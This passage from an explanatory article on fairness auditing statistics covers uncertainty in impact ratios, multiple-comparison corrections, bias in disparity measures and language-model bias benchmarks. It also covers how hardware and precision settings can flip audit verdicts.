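That second result exposes a weakness in their test, which checks whether the gap is zero. The test, which they present as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds, in effect sets the tolerance to zero, so a gap that nobody would mind will fail if the group is large enough. The intervals are still useful, because an auditor can compare them with any tolerance.

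The method also works for ratios. The bank's impact ratio of 0.69 has a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.82. Because this interval includes 0.8, the bank's failure under the four-fifths rule is less certain than its failure under a tolerance of 0.05. A one-sided test at the 5% level would still narrowly confirm the four-fifths failure.

A single decision changes an impact ratio more when the sample is small. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on decisions about invented job candidates, loan applicants and patients, presenting each profile under six kinds of name that suggested different combinations of race and sex. One of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt had an impact ratio below 0.80. In that case, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of job candidates with white male names and 64.6% of those with black female names, a ratio of 0.774.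 The model judged each of 24 profiles twice, so these rates represent 24 and 31 acceptances out of 48. One more acceptance for a white male name would have raised the ratio to 25 ÷ 31 = 0.81, above the 0.80 threshold.

Every group had the same profiles, which largely explains why only one combination failed. If each of the six groups had consisted of 48 unrelated candidates, all with a true acceptance rate of 57%, the lowest rate would usually have been less than four-fifths of the highest by chance alone. The one failure may not be noise, however. The model also scored each candidate, and a separate test found that the groups' scores differed more consistently than chance would explain in four combinations, all in hiring. But in those four, the average scores of the highest and lowest groups differed by less than 3 points out of 100.

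### Many groups at once

In the earlier example of 40 groups and 780 pairs, testing each pair at the 5% level would flag about 39 pairs by chance even if the classifier treated everyone alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It makes even one false flag unlikely but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Tang and colleagues used in their simulations, instead limits the expected share of flags that are false.

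With only three groups (A, B1 and B2), the correction has little effect. Even at a significance level of a third of 5%, the gaps of 29 and 20 points are clearly above a tolerance of 0.05. The 9-point gap is significantly different from zero but not significantly above the tolerance.

Reporting only the largest gap doesn't avoid the problem, because chance differences inflate that gap. If each of the 40 groups has 25 applicants and the classifier accepts 39.4% of every group in the long run, each group's measured rate has a standard error of about 10 points. The highest and lowest rates will then typically be about 42 points apart. If the same 1,000 applicants were divided into six equal groups, the typical difference would still be almost 10 points.

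Morla and colleagues found an error in an earlier draft of their paper. They had compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same input, and had taken a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of disparity. They now prove that with normally distributed noise and no disparity, the expected ratio is 2.25. The remedy is to compare the spread across the six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce across six groups.

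*De-biasing "bias" measurement* shows that every common summary of disparities across groups has this upward bias, including the average deviation and the variance. For the variance, the size of the bias is known:

expected variance between measured rates = true variance + average sampling variance

An auditor can therefore estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, needs a further correction because each resample adds noise. Ordinary bootstrap intervals often miss the true value. On the Adult data, differences between groups were significant without the corrections but not with both. The corrected variance describes the groups as a whole, though, so it can't show which group is worst off.

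Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate bounds that hold for all groups at the same time. An auditor can then pick out the worst group after seeing the results, since the bounds already allow for the search. Tang and colleagues report that a high-risk COMPAS rating was correct at least 15 percentage points less often for white women under 25 than for everyone with such a rating. But they calculated each subgroup's interval separately, without allowing for a search, so the most extreme result deserves some caution.

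Experiments in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggest that measures based on hypothesis tests can encourage developers to gather more data, while other measures discourage it. This effect must depend on who bears the burden of proof. A company does better with less data if it fails only when a violation is proven, but it needs more data if it has to show that its gap is within the tolerance.

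An auditor who tests after every batch of applicants and stops at the first significant result has many chances of a false alarm, as does one who tests many groups. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) points out that most existing tests assume a fixed dataset and a single hypothesised value such as zero. The paper develops tolerance-based tests for auditors who collect a model's outputs step by step and can request only a limited number.

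### When the same model gives a different verdict

A verdict can also change without any change in the applicants or the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware and software, so a score just below the threshold on one machine may be just above it on another. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how often this affects an audit. They kept the trained models, records and thresholds fixed and varied only how computers ran the models. The models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and readmission to hospital.

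Changing only the arithmetic had little effect. On one graphics processor, it changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions and no verdicts in the planned tests. The cheaper configurations that companies often use, which store numbers less precisely and may run on different software, had a larger effect. One changed 3,654 of the same decisions.

Zhang and Chu examined 60 pass-or-fail verdicts at a tolerance of 0.05 for the small language model and two simpler kinds of classifier. The 95% interval for the gap contained 0.05 in 17 cases. The configurations that used fewer resources changed 6 of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed.

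The researchers decided to divide the verdicts by whether the interval contained the 0.05 tolerance after seeing the results. Distance from the tolerance would have predicted the changes just as well, since the 17 gaps closest to 0.05 also include all six changes. But the pattern held for a larger language model, where they had fixed the rule in advance. Two of the five verdicts whose interval contained 0.05 changed, and none of the other 15 did. A verdict can still change when its interval excludes 0.05, as one did at a different decision threshold, where the interval ran from 0.065 to 0.081.

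The clearest example is the larger model's predictions of who has a job. The gap in selection rates between men and women was 0.057 in the reference configuration, which fails, and 0.042 in a configuration with 8-bit numbers, which passes. But the 8-bit configuration also gave the favourable prediction to 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that both configurations selected the same number of people, the gap was 0.054 and the model failed again, so most of the reduction had come from selecting more people.

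A company could try several configurations and report the one that passed. Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor, not the company, list the acceptable configurations before seeing any scores and report the full range of results. The auditor should also choose the groups, the weights and the statistical test in advance. Weighting people to match California's population changed 4 of the 96 verdicts on the census tasks in the reference configurations, with no change to the computers.
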